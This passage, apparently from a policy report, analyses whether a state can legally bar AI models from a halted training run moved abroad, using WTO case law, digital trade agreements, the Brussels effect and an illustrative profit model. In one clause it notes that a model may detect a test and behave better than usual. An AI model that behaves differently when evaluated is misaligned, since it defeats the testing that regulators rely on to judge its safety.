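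The explanation need not always include a full transcript. A company whose model matched in a query test could submit its weights to a neutral laboratory for a more accurate comparison. A dispute in July 2025 showed the need for such a laboratory. An anonymous group published evidence that a Huawei model was derived from an Alibaba model, which Huawei denied. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that the group's analysis disappeared from the internet and that no neutral party was able to repeat it.

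A developer accused of repeating the run can't clear itself with the model's weights, so it would need records. B can reasonably demand them from the company that A ordered to stop, because that company knows from the day of the order what it will have to prove. If a firm is not on the list, B would have to prove the firm's connection to the halted run, probably using an informant or documents from A.

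B must also decide what happens to a model while the question is open. If A was worried about bad medical advice, B could leave the model on sale with a warning until the laboratory reports. If A had found that the model could help someone make a pathogen, B would have good reason to suspend sales before the report, even though an innocent company might lose several weeks of income.

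## Whether trade law allows a ban based on training

Customary international law leaves B free to refuse trade, but nearly every state has given up much of that freedom by joining the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has more than 160 members. If B and C are both members, C's government can bring a complaint against B's ban, but the developer cannot, because only governments may use the procedure. A panel, usually of three trade specialists, decides the complaint, and until 2019 the loser could appeal to a standing Appellate Body. No WTO panel has ruled on a ban on AI models, so the closest precedents concern things like shrimp, seal fur and online betting.

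### Goods and services

The WTO has one main agreement for goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and another for services, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). If the developer ships the weights to B on a disk, the disk is a good. If customers in B pay to send questions to a model that runs in C, they are buying a service. Weights that a customer downloads could count as either. WTO members have discussed since 1998 whether software delivered electronically is a good or a service and have not agreed.

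The answer matters because GATT's main duties cover all goods, and its Article XI forbids members to ban imports or limit their quantity. Under GATS, B must treat all foreign countries equally, but it has to admit foreign suppliers and treat them like its own only in the sectors it has listed in a schedule of commitments. If B never listed computer services, it could keep out foreign models that run abroad, as long as it applied the ban equally to all foreign countries.

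Many states, including the United States and EU members, listed computer services in the 1990s, before anyone sold access to a language model. The Appellate Body has rejected arguments similar to the one these states could make, that they never meant to cover AI. In 2005, in a case that Antigua and Barbuda brought over online gambling, it held that the United States had opened its gambling market by listing "other recreational services", and that a ban on remote betting amounted to a quota of zero. In 2009 it held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings covered music sold online. A state's commitment on data processing therefore probably covers paid access to a model.

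A third agreement, on technical barriers to trade, applies only to goods. It covers compulsory rules on a product's characteristics "or their related processes and production methods". C would argue that training is a related process, since it gives a model all its abilities. B could reply that a stop order leaves no trace in the weights. But B might not want to win this argument, because the agreement lets a state pursue any legitimate aim, including national security, whereas GATT has a closed list of permitted aims. The agreement does forbid rules that restrict trade more than necessary, and it normally requires a state to publish a draft rule, invite comments and give exporters time to adapt. A state can skip the comments for urgent problems of safety or security, as B would have to if the developer needs only 46 days to finish the run.

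### When two models are alike

*The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* (Garg, 2026) describes two principles of non-discrimination central to the WTO system. Most-favoured-nation treatment requires B to treat all its trading partners equally. National treatment forbids B to favour its own products over imports. Both principles apply only to "like" products, so C must first show that the relocated model is like another model that B admits.

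To decide whether two products are alike, panels consider their physical properties, uses, tariff classification and consumers' preferences. Suppose a company in another country sells a model of the same size as the relocated one, with similar test scores and a similar price, and no authority ever halted its training. Customers would switch freely between the two, so a panel would very likely find them alike. B's best precedent is a 2001 ruling on France's asbestos ban, in which the Appellate Body held that a product's danger to health can make it unlike its substitutes. But that argument depends on what the relocated model can do, so the two are still alike if the other model has the same dangerous ability.

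B may treat two like models differently if it does not put imports at a disadvantage as a group. B could argue that its ban also applies to its own developers, but in practice almost every model from a relocated run would be foreign. In a 2014 ruling on seal products, the Appellate Body held that under GATT a rule that harms the competitive position of like imports is discriminatory, even if the state had a good reason for it. The state has to present that reason when it claims an exception. B would therefore probably lose on discrimination and need an exception.

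### The dispute over process conditions

For years many trade lawyers thought that conditions on how a product is made were inherently suspect. This view comes largely from two GATT panel rulings, in 1991 and 1994, on an American ban on tuna from countries whose fishing fleets killed too many dolphins. The 1991 panel reasoned that the rules on internal regulation cover measures that affect products as such, and that the dolphins' deaths did not affect the tuna as a product. It therefore treated the measure as an import ban, which Article XI forbids. The 1994 panel added that the general exceptions do not let a state use trade bans to make other countries change their domestic policies. GATT's members never adopted either report, but both were influential.

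The worry behind them is reasonable. The trade lawyer John Jackson feared that bans on tuna could lead to bans on goods from countries with lower wages. A country gains from trade partly because other countries do things differently, and if each importing country could insist on its own methods, exporters would lose that advantage. Most of these demands would also come from countries with large markets.

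In a 2000 article in the *European Journal of International Law*, Robert Howse and Donald Regan criticized the distinction between products and processes. They found no basis for it in GATT's text, because a law against selling tuna caught in a certain way plainly affects the sale of tuna. They also argued that two physically identical products are not "like" if they differ in a way that matters to a policy with no protectionist purpose. In their view, a country that applies the same process rule to everyone coerces nobody, since it only declines to buy goods whose production it considers wrong. They were more critical of bans that depend on the exporting country's policies, because such bans also exclude producers who did nothing objectionable.

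Steve Charnovitz, in the *Yale Journal of International Law* in 2002, called the illegality of process conditions a myth. Since 1947, GATT has had an exception for the products of prison labour, which depends entirely on how the goods were made. He sorted process conditions into rules about how a product was made, about its producer and about government policy, much like Scott's levels of transaction, firm and country. He thought rules about government policy, such as a bar on every model trained in C, were the hardest to defend. The United States has gone further with Brazil. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), an American investigation of forced labour led to an extra duty of 12.5 per cent on Brazilian products in general, with some exemptions, so the duty may apply even to goods from a factory that never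 used forced labour.

In later rulings, the Appellate Body has not accepted Howse and Regan's reading of "like", because it judges likeness mainly by competition between products. But it has accepted Charnovitz's main point, that the general exceptions can cover process conditions. The remaining difference is who bears the burden of proof. On Howse and Regan's reading, C would have to prove that B's rule is protectionist, whereas under the exceptions B has to justify its rule.

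### Shrimp and turtles

The leading case began with sea turtles that drowned in shrimp nets. From 1987 the United States required its shrimp trawlers to protect turtles in certain areas by making shorter tows or using turtle excluder devices, which are grids in the net with an opening that lets turtles escape. In 1989 Congress passed Section 609, which banned imports of shrimp caught with methods that may harm turtles. A foreign country could avoid the ban if American officials certified that its waters posed no threat to turtles or that its rules were comparable to America's.

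The State Department at first applied the law only to 14 countries in and around the Caribbean, and gave them three years to adapt. An American environmental group sued, and in December 1995 the court ordered the department to apply the ban worldwide by 1 May 1996, which left every other exporter four months. India said it had about 47,000 mechanised nets to deal with.

India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. According to the case study *US – Shrimp*, the United States did not dispute that its ban breached Article XI and relied entirely on the general exceptions in Article XX. A state can use these exceptions only if its measure serves one of the listed aims, such as protecting human life or conserving exhaustible natural resources, and complies with the article's opening paragraph, the chapeau. The chapeau forbids a state to apply the measure as "arbitrary or unjustifiable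 discrimination" or as a disguised restriction on trade.

In *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (1998), the WTO Appellate Body observed that making market access depend on another country's policies may be "a common aspect" of the measures that Article XX permits. It reasoned that most of the article's exceptions would be useless if all such measures were unlawful. It reversed the first panel's ruling, made earlier that year, that Article XX could not cover these measures at all because they threatened the trading system.

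The ban then passed the first test. Turtles are an exhaustible resource, since a species can die out. The relation between the ban and their conservation was "close and real", and American trawlers had to follow similar rules. The judges also considered whether the United States could protect turtles in Asian waters. They found "a sufficient nexus" between the United States and the turtles, because turtles migrate and all the species concerned also occur in American waters. The judges expressly declined to decide whether Article XX has a territorial limit, so the case does not settle whether a country can use it to protect animals that never enter its territory.

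The United States still lost, because of how it had applied the law:

- Officials accepted only rules that were essentially the same as America's, without asking whether they suited local conditions.
- They refused shrimp from an uncertified country even if the trawler that caught it had used an approved device.
- The government had negotiated a turtle agreement with countries in the Americas but had made no serious attempt with the four complainants.
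- It had given the Caribbean countries more time and more technical help.
- A country that applied for certification had no hearing, no written reasons and no appeal.

*Understanding the WTO*, the organisation's own guide, likewise explains that the United States lost because it discriminated between members, not because it protected the environment.

The United States left Section 609 unchanged, but in July 1999 the State Department issued new guidelines that accepted any programme "comparable in effectiveness" to America's, even one that did not use the devices. Officials had to consider local conditions, tell a country why it seemed unlikely to be certified and invite further evidence. American diplomats also began to work on an agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. Musto and Redgwell point out that there was no global agreement on turtles, and that the only regional one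 did not apply where the complainants fished.

Malaysia brought the case back in 2000, arguing that the United States had to conclude an agreement before it could ban anything and that its standards were still unilateral. The Appellate Body, in its second report on *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (2001), rejected both arguments. It reasoned that requiring an agreement would let any negotiating country veto the measure. It was enough that the United States had made serious, good-faith efforts to reach one, comparable to those it had made in the Americas. The new standard was also flexible enough, because exporters could choose their own way to protect turtles. The ban has been lawful since 2001, on condition that the efforts to reach an agreement continue.

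Thailand required its trawlers to use the devices and won certification while its complaint was still pending. Malaysia never applied, arguing that the American rules did not suit its fishermen, who caught shrimp mainly in nets meant for fish. India lost access for its wild-caught shrimp in the late 2010s, but most of the shrimp it sells to the United States comes from ponds, and the law exempts farmed shrimp.

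### Seals and palm oil

The EU banned most seal products in 2009 because many Europeans considered the hunts cruel. Canada and Norway complained. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, an aim listed in Article XX. The EU did not have to show that seals or hunters affected anyone's safety in Europe. B may therefore invoke a moral conviction of its own people, even though the conduct they object to happens elsewhere. The judges again left open whether Article XX has a territorial limit.

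The EU lost on the chapeau because of its exception for seals hunted by Inuit and other indigenous people. Nearly all of Greenland's products qualified, while Canadian Inuit had much more trouble, and the EU had not done enough to help them. Some of the exception's criteria were also so vague that products of commercial hunts might qualify.

Two later panels, on complaints by Malaysia and Indonesia, dealt with biofuel from palm oil. When farmers switch existing fields from food to fuel, other farmers may clear forest to grow the missing food. The EU therefore limited how much certain crop-based fuels could count towards its renewable energy targets, and set a stricter limit, leading to a phase-out by 2030, for crops with a high risk of this effect. Only palm oil met the criteria for high risk. In 2024 and 2025 the panels accepted that the EU could in principle restrict a fuel for this reason,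 but faulted it for not reviewing its data in time and for poorly designing the procedure by which producers could prove that their palm oil was low-risk.

These rulings help B because they allow a looser connection between a product and a harm than in the shrimp case. A litre of palm fuel, for example, may come from a plantation that replaced no forest. But the panel in Malaysia's case applied the agreement on technical barriers to the EU's limits, so B's ban may fall under that agreement too. The criticism of old data could also apply to B, because a cutoff measured in training operations will soon be out of date.

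Compliance has been slow. *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (EEAS, 2026) reports that the Commission adopted amendments in April 2026 to settle both disputes, but the European Parliament objected to them on 8 July, so they could not take effect in September as planned.

### The dispute over the carbon charge

Russia brought the first WTO case against the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism in May 2025. The Climate Litigation Database lists claims under GATT and the agreements on subsidies and import licensing, among others. Russia also challenges the free emissions allowances that European industry still receives. According to Garg, a sector's eligibility depends partly on how much it exports, and Russia argues that this makes the allowances a prohibited export subsidy.

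The EU refused to hold consultations and, in July 2026, objected to Russia's request for a panel. A defending state can block such a request only once, and members agreed to set up the panel on 25 September (Ziegler, *Panel to review EU carbon border adjustment mechanism and emissions trading scheme*, 2026). The panel had not reported by early December. The United States has also taken an interest, according to the headline of Euronews' *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers* (2026).

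If the panel reaches the climate questions, it may have to decide whether two identical tonnes of steel count as alike when making one caused more emissions. It may also have to decide whether the exceptions cover emissions that occur entirely abroad but warm the whole planet. Both answers would be useful to B. A dangerous model in C is more like those emissions than like a migratory turtle, because it may do harm in B without ever entering B's territory.

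### State B's ban under the exceptions

If B bars the relocated model, C complains, and the panel finds that the ban breaches B's basic duties, B has to justify the ban under Article XX of GATT or the similar Article XIV of GATS. B cannot rely on the conservation exception that justified the shrimp ban, because it covers only natural resources and GATS has no equivalent.

If A halted the run because the model could help someone make a pathogen, B can rely on the exception for human life and health. It could also do so if the risk was harmful medical advice. A risk to computer networks fits the GATT exceptions less well, but GATS also has a public order exception, which covers a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. B could invoke public morals if its people think it wrong to profit from a run that a safety authority stopped, but it would need evidence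 of that belief, such as earlier laws or public debates.

B must also deal with the unanswered question about territory. Its position is strong if it aims to protect people in B who use the model. If it aims to prevent the training run in C from endangering people everywhere, it would have to extend the shrimp ruling, perhaps by arguing that pathogens cross borders at least as easily as the turtles in that case.

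**Necessity.** The exceptions for health, morals and public order require a measure to be "necessary". Panels weigh the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim and how far it restricts trade. Few aims matter more than preventing mass death, so B would do well on importance. Contribution is harder to show if B fears attackers abroad, because a ban on sales does little to stop them. B could reply that the ban deters other developers from moving their training runs. In a 2007 case on Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres, the Appellate Body accepted that a measure may take time to show results, and that a state may predict those results by reasoning as well as with figures. B would still have to give grounds for expecting developers to respond.

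The ban must also be necessary for each product it covers. B's case for banning a version of the model fine-tuned for lawyers would be weaker if that version had lost the dangerous ability. If B can't tell whether the ability is gone, it should say so in its statute and let the seller try to prove that it is.

**Less restrictive alternatives.** C may propose measures that restrict trade less. B then has to explain why they are not reasonably available or would not give it the level of protection it has chosen. The most obvious alternative is to test the finished model and admit it if it passes. B could also require safeguards, limit sales to approved customers or monitor how people use the model.

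Much depends on how reliable the tests are. If B's laboratory can tell whether a model gives real help with pathogens, B does not need to know where the model was trained, and a process condition looks excessive. If a model may detect a test and behave better than usual, or if customers can easily remove its safeguards, a pass proves much less. B can then argue that the history of the training run is evidence that no product test can replace. B may also choose to accept only a very low level of risk. In the asbestos case, the Appellate Body accepted that France need not rely on careful handling when it had decided to stop the spread of asbestos-related disease altogether.

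But B has to be consistent. If A halted the run only as a precaution, that reason is weaker once the model exists and B can study it, so B would have to show that the uncertainty remains.

**Even-handed application.** The last step is the chapeau, on which defending states have often lost even though the judges accepted their aims:

| Measure and ruling | Aim | Why the state lost |
|---|---|---|
| American shrimp ban, 1998 | Conserving turtles | Rigid rules, unequal negotiations and no fair procedure |
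| American ban on online gambling, 2005 | Public morals and public order | A federal law seemed to let domestic firms take remote bets on horse races |
| Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres, 2007 | Preventing disease from mosquitoes that breed in dumped tyres | Brazil exempted its regional trading partners, and its courts let in used tyres |
| EU ban on seal products, 2014 | Public morals | The exception for indigenous hunters favoured Greenland |
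| EU limits on palm oil fuel, 2024 and 2025 | Limiting emissions from cleared land | Old data and a poor procedure for exemptions |

The gambling case would be the most serious problem for B. Suppose a company in B sells its own model, which was trained with 10^27 operations without anyone halting it and gives as much help with pathogens as the relocated one. Both models then pose the same danger to B's users, but B allows the local one to be sold, so it could hardly persuade a panel that the ban protects health. B could say that only the foreign developer defied a safety order, but this difference concerns obedience, and B's stated aim is safety. The shrimp ban passed this part of the test because American trawlers had to protect turtles too.

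B has a much better answer if its own law would have stopped both runs. It may also have a good answer if the local company sells its model only with safeguards that B's regulator has approved. In that case B must let the relocated model's developer apply for the same approval, and must accept different safeguards if they work equally well. The 1998 ruling also calls for a hearing, written reasons and a right of appeal, which B can provide cheaply. The dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels shows that a state can treat sellers differently if it keeps to its stated aim. The WTO Appellate Body (2018) accepted American labelling rules that were stricter for fisheries where dolphins faced greater risks.

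B would find it hard to act quickly while meeting its duty to negotiate. The American talks took years, and C's developer may finish in weeks. The duty is not absolute, since the Appellate Body based it partly on the migration of turtles and on the American statute's own instruction to negotiate. A panel would probably let B act at once against an imminent danger if B opened talks with C and other host states at the same time. B would be safer starting talks before any authority has halted a run, and making the same offer to every country with large data centres.

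### The security exception

B could try to avoid most of this by invoking national security. Article XXI of GATT and a matching article in GATS let a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in circumstances involving war "or other emergency in international relations", nuclear materials, or supplies for armed forces. Neither article has a chapeau, so B would not have to show that it treats domestic and foreign models alike.

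The United States has long maintained that only the state concerned can judge whether the security exception applies. In 2019 a panel rejected that view in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, a case about Russia's restrictions on road and rail transport from Ukraine through Russia to Central Asia. The panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed. It said the term covers armed conflict, latent conflict, or heightened tension or crisis, but not ordinary political or economic disputes. In an emergency, a state may largely define its own security interests, provided it acts in good faith and its measures have some plausible connection with those interests. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly met the test.

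Later panels used the same approach with different results. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency. This justified measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not the failure to prosecute a pirate channel that copied the broadcaster's programmes, since prosecution would not have required dealings with Qatar. In December 2022 panels rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because worldwide overproduction of steel was not an emergency in international relations. Another panel that month held that American concerns about Hong Kong were not serious enough to be an emergency, partly because the United States and Hong Kong still traded much as before.

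Under these rulings, a dangerous model is not by itself an emergency in international relations, so B would need to show a crisis between states. If C's government were completing the run for its armed forces while threatening its neighbours, B would have a good case, and it might also rely on the words about military supplies. If C is a friendly country that is less strict about AI risk, and B continues to buy its chips and cars, the defence would probably fail. B could argue that the drafters of 1947 could not have foreseen a technology that might threaten many countries at once. A panel might be sympathetic, but it would have to stretch the 2019 reasoning to agree.

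The EU may use the same defence for its carbon charge. In July 2026 it told other WTO members that it had in effect suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia to protect its essential security interests. Russia's war against Ukraine is an emergency under the 2019 test. If the panel decides the case on that ground, it may never rule on whether the charge complies with the ordinary rules.

### What a ruling is worth

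A WTO panel's report binds the parties once the members adopt it, which normally happens almost automatically. But members can't adopt a report while an appeal is pending, and since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals. The United States blocks new appointments because it thinks the judges invented obligations that members never accepted. On 24 November 2026, according to the WTO, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies. It was the 102nd such proposal, and the United States again rejected it.

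A government that loses can therefore appeal and leave the case undecided indefinitely. The United States appealed against a report on its clean-energy tax credits in February 2026 (Bahamas Trade Info, *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*, 2026). The EU appealed against a report on its duties on Indonesian biodiesel in September 2025, even though it regularly calls for a working appeals system (Bahamas Trade Info, *EU appeals dispute panel report regarding duties on imports of biodiesel*, 2025).

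Some members, including the EU, China, Japan and Brazil, have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators instead. If B and C both belong to this arrangement, a ruling against B's ban would be binding. Otherwise, B can prevent a binding result by appealing. C might then retaliate without permission, as EU law has allowed the Commission to do since 2021 when an opponent blocks a case this way. In October 2026, members were discussing whether to make panel reports final but had not agreed on any reform.

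Even a binding ruling takes effect slowly. If B loses, it gets a reasonable time to change its rule, and C may impose trade sanctions of equivalent value only if B fails to do so. C's developer gets no compensation for sales it lost in the meantime. The shrimp dispute lasted five years, and the American ban remained in place throughout. B could therefore keep an unlawful ban for most of a model's commercial life with little legal penalty. A small state might still hesitate, because C could impose tariffs on that state's exports long before any panel reported.

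### Trade agreements with digital chapters

Many newer trade agreements have chapters on digital trade that avoid the classification problem. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, in force since 2018, forbids discrimination between like "digital products". It defines these as computer programs, text, images and other digitally encoded products that are made for sale and can be sent electronically. Downloaded weights seem to fit this definition, so if B and C are both parties to the agreement, C could challenge the ban without first proving that weights are a good.

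These chapters could also make it harder for B to get evidence. The trans-Pacific agreement forbids a party from demanding the source code of mass-market software as a condition of selling it. The weights are probably not source code, since nobody wrote them, but the program that trained the model is. B would need that program to repeat part of a run or to compare it with the one in A. A 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada also protects algorithms, but lets a regulator demand code for a specific investigation if it keeps the code confidential. B could use such an exception to investigate a run it suspects was relocated, but not to collect training code from every developer in advance. In October 2023 the American government stopped supporting rules that protect source code in talks at the WTO, to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.

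These agreements would also help B, because the security exceptions in both let a party take measures that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, even when there is no war or emergency. A government that bars a model because it could attack power grids would find the ban much easier to defend under these exceptions than at the WTO. But C could complain at the WTO instead, where the narrower exception would apply.

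## When losing a market changes what a developer does

Even if B's bar survives every legal challenge, it will stop the training run in C only if the developer would rather give up the model than its customers in B. Companies often change their products to keep a large market. Bradford (2012) described in *The Brussels Effect* how EU rules come to govern businesses in countries that never adopted them, and other researchers have used her theory to predict how AI developers will respond to European law.

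### Five conditions for the Brussels effect

A company that meets a strict new rule in the EU has three choices. It can leave the European market, make a separate version for Europe, or follow the European rule everywhere. The third outcome is the de facto Brussels effect. If the company then presses its own government to impose the same rule on its competitors, and succeeds, there is a de jure effect too. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, gives five conditions for a state to have this kind of influence:

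1. It has a large market compared with the others open to the company.
2. It has the expertise and legal power to enforce its rules, above all by shutting out companies that break them.
3. It wants stricter rules than other states have.
4. It regulates something that can't move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can go to another financial centre.
5. The company can't keep different standards for different markets, or would lose money by doing so.

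The car industry shows why the first condition matters. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe. Korean and Japanese makers had many European customers and adapted to it.

Bradford calls the fifth condition non-divisibility. In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, she distinguishes legal, technical and economic reasons for it. For example, two global companies can't merge in America and stay separate in Europe, so in practice they need the approval of the strictest competition authority. The reason is economic when a manufacturer could run two production lines but finds that one is cheaper.

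B's bar fits the last two conditions oddly. B's customers can't move, but the training run can, and in the example it already has. The run is also non-divisible, since the developer can't stop it for B and finish it for everyone else. This gives B less influence than it might seem to, because sales are easy to divide, and the developer can refuse accounts from B while accepting them from other countries. If B objects to the run itself, no special version of the model would satisfy it, so the developer has to either stop the run or leave B's market. Bradford thinks companies rarely leave the EU market, but her examples are products such as cosmetics and breakfast cereal, whose makers could comply and still have something to sell.

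### A forecast from 2022 and what companies did

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the theory to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. In their analysis, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU market, and then whether to sell its EU-compliant product elsewhere too.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected the size of the EU market to keep most large companies in it. They roughly estimated the EU's share of the world AI market in three ways, getting 15 per cent from its share of world output, 20 per cent from spending on AI, and 22 per cent from its share of the software market. Whether companies that stay also follow EU rules elsewhere depends partly on how early in development the EU and non-EU versions of a product have to diverge. A company can cheaply add a label for European users alone, but if a rule affects the foundations of a system, the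 company may have to build and maintain two systems. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a worldwide effect likely for some of the products classed as high-risk in the draft AI Act, such as medical devices and certain software for managing workers.

Nobody can check most of that forecast yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, but the expectation that companies would stay has held up well. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. In the EU, 11 per cent of releases came later than in the United States or not at all. The UK figure was 7 per cent. Meta delayed or withheld releases most often, including about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU. The rate generally fell over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies delayed no public release in either market.

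GovAI's researchers attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but their data end before August 2026, when the Commission could first enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. They had to infer companies' reasons from public sources, and companies have an interest in blaming the law. Many European policymakers suspect that American companies held products back to make a political point, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

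Individual cases show what companies do when European law gets in their way:

- Google launched AI Overviews, its machine-written search summaries, in the United States in May 2024 and in more than 100 countries after that, but the first EU countries had to wait until March 2025. Jackson (2025), in *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, reports delays by Meta and Apple as well.
- In September 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2, a family of open models. Its licence gave no rights in the versions that handle images to people living in the EU or companies based there.
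- Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it four weeks later with an age check for Italians and a form with which Europeans could object to the use of their data in training.
- Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts in June 2024, after a request from the Irish regulator. It went ahead in May 2025 and let people object.

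In the last two cases, pressure from regulators affected what went into a model. But Meta kept training on posts the pause didn't cover, so it had found a way to divide even training by market. The Llama case is closest to B's problem, because Meta finished the models and excluded Europe. It gave up little income because it was giving the weights away.

None of these companies abandoned a large model worldwide to satisfy a European regulator, and none of the regulators asked for that. The delays were also short compared with what B has in mind. The longest the EU went without the web version of the top-ranked model was 71 days, for Claude 3 Opus, and European programmers could use that model through its API from the first day. If a model sells evenly over a year and the EU accounts for a fifth of its sales, a complete 71-day absence from the EU would cost the developer about 4 per cent of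 the year's sales.

### The developer's calculation

A simple model shows how much larger a sacrifice B would be asking for. It is only illustrative, and the numbers are invented. Suppose the developer cares about nothing but expected profit, and let:

- *R* be the worldwide profit from selling the finished model, before the costs below
- *s* be the barring states' share of that profit
- *p* be the chance that the bar holds
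- *I* be the value of using the model internally
- *K* be the cost of moving the run and finishing it
- *F* be the profit from a permitted alternative, such as a smaller model.

If the developer finishes the run, it can expect to lose a fraction *ps* of its sales profit. It therefore stops if

*F* > (1 − *ps*)*R* + *I* − *K*.

If *R* = 100, *K* = 20, *F* = 40 and *I* = 0, finishing the run without a bar is worth 80, twice as much as the alternative. With a bar, the developer stops only if *ps* is above 0.4. To stop the developer, a bar that is certain to hold must therefore cover more than 40 per cent of the market, and one with an 80 per cent chance of holding must cover more than half.

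The EU's share of 15 to 22 per cent would fall well short on its own. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that the EU and the United States together account for more than half of AI spending, so B would probably need both in its coalition.

Ordinary regulation needs much less. The European Commission estimated that the draft AI Act would add at most 6 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing a high-risk system. A company would normally pay that to keep a fifth of the world's customers. In the example, the developer would have to give up 40, the difference between 80 and the alternative, to keep EU customers worth about 20. The recorded cases of the Brussels effect are ones where complying costs less than losing the market, so they are little guide to what the developer would do here.

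B and its allies could also try to change the other terms. Better identification of barred models raises *p*, while accounts opened abroad and political hesitation lower it. A route to approval raises *F*. Suppose the developer could finish the run under supervision in A, add safeguards and expect a profit of 60. If *ps* was above 0.2, it would prefer that to moving. The EU alone could then just about deter the move, if its share was 22 per cent and the bar was almost certain to hold.

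A can also raise *K* by keeping the checkpoint from leaving. Repeating the whole run takes about two and a half times as much computation as finishing it, so *K* might rise from 20 to 50, which would lower the threshold for *ps* from 0.4 to 0.1. A repeated run is much harder to identify, but even if the bar had only a 30 per cent chance of holding, states with a little over a third of the market could deter one. To deter finishing the run from the checkpoint, they would need about 44 per cent of the market, even with a 90 per cent chance that the bar holds. On these numbers, securing the checkpoint helps more than being able to recognise models trained from it.

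B's bar has less influence as the developer spends more of *K*, because money already spent no longer affects the decision. The threshold is 0.5 when the developer has paid half of *K* and 0.6 when it has paid all of it. By then the model is finished, and the bar affects only whether the developer sells it.

Real developers don't maximise profit this precisely. Some would obey A's order out of conviction or to keep their staff, even without the threat of being barred from the market. Others would fear that a rival was about to release a better model, which lowers *F* because a smaller model sells badly beside a stronger one. If *F* falls to 20, the threshold rises to 0.6.

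### A model that needs no customers

So far the example has assumed that the finished model is valuable only for its sales. If the developer can also use it internally, and that use is worth *I* = 50, the threshold for *ps* rises from 0.4 to 0.9. With *I* = 70 the threshold would be 1.1, which *ps* can't reach because its maximum is 1. Even a perfectly enforced bar on sales in every country would then fail to deter the developer, because internal use alone would bring in 50 after the cost of 20, while the alternative would bring in only 40.

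The wider bar, on everything the developer sells, can still work. Suppose its other products earn 100, spread over the same countries in the same proportions, and that it loses the barring states' share of this too if it finishes the run. The condition becomes

*F* > (1 − *ps*)*R* + *I* − *K* − *ps* × 100.

| Value of internal use | *ps* needed if B bars the model | *ps* needed if B bars all the developer's products |
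|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 70 | No bar is enough | 0.55 |

Where both bars can work, the wider one roughly halves the threshold, but the legal case for it is weaker. Even at a threshold of 0.55, a coalition with more than half the market would have to act together against a company whose other products nobody has faulted.

Internal use is likely to be worth most if the model is good at AI research, because it can then help the developer build its next product. A model that writes advertisements, by contrast, earns little unless somebody buys the advertisements. If a successor will earn 20 a month and the relocated model brings it forward by three months, internal use is worth 60, and no bar on the relocated model alone is enough to change the developer's decision. The developer can also sell the successor in B, unless B's definition covers models that a barred model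 only helped to design.

Developers already keep their strongest models to themselves for long periods. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. She also reports that people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use because of safety concerns, and that some want to stop training new models altogether. One idea is for companies to keep the models and sell the models' output in fields such as science and mathematics.

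If developers routinely kept their models internal and sold what the models produced, a bar on selling access to a model would miss much of the income from it. Customers in B might buy a drug design or finished software without ever querying the model. B would have to either admit such products or adopt the broad definition that would also exclude an accounting program. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and an unreleased model has already caused harm at Hugging Face, outside the company that developed it.

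Most companies can't rely on internal use alone, because they have to pay for engineers and electricity long before a successor earns any money. They need sales or investors in the meantime, but a government doesn't. If C pays to finish the run, *K* falls to zero for the developer, and the threshold with no internal use rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If C wants the model for its armed forces or intelligence services, it may not care whether the model makes a profit. A state laboratory may also have no other products for B to exclude, in which case the wider bar adds no pressure.

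### Fish, forced labour and carbon

The best evidence of what happens when a large market closes comes from fishing. Since 2010 the EU has required certificates showing that imported fish was legally caught. If a country doesn't control illegal fishing, the European Commission first gives it a formal warning, known as a yellow card. If the country still does too little, it gets a red card, and the EU bans its fish.

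*Economic impacts of the European Union carding system on global fish trade* estimated the effect with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them, so that researchers can see how much a policy has changed it. It found that a country's fish exports to the EU fell by an average of 23 per cent after a yellow card (a warning) and 83 per cent after a red card (a ban). The yellow card reduced trade about as much as a 5 per cent tariff would, and the red card about as much as a 43 per cent tariff.

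By early 2016 the EU had approached almost 50 countries, most of which carried out key reforms without a formal warning, according to *Third-country carding process* (2016) by IUU Watch, a coalition of campaign groups. Twenty countries got yellow cards, and nine of them had reformed enough to have the cards removed. Four countries got red cards. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2018) later counted 25 yellow cards and six red. Thailand rewrote its fisheries laws while under a yellow card, as Naiki and Rakpong describe in *EU–Third Country Dialogue on IUU Fishing* (2022).

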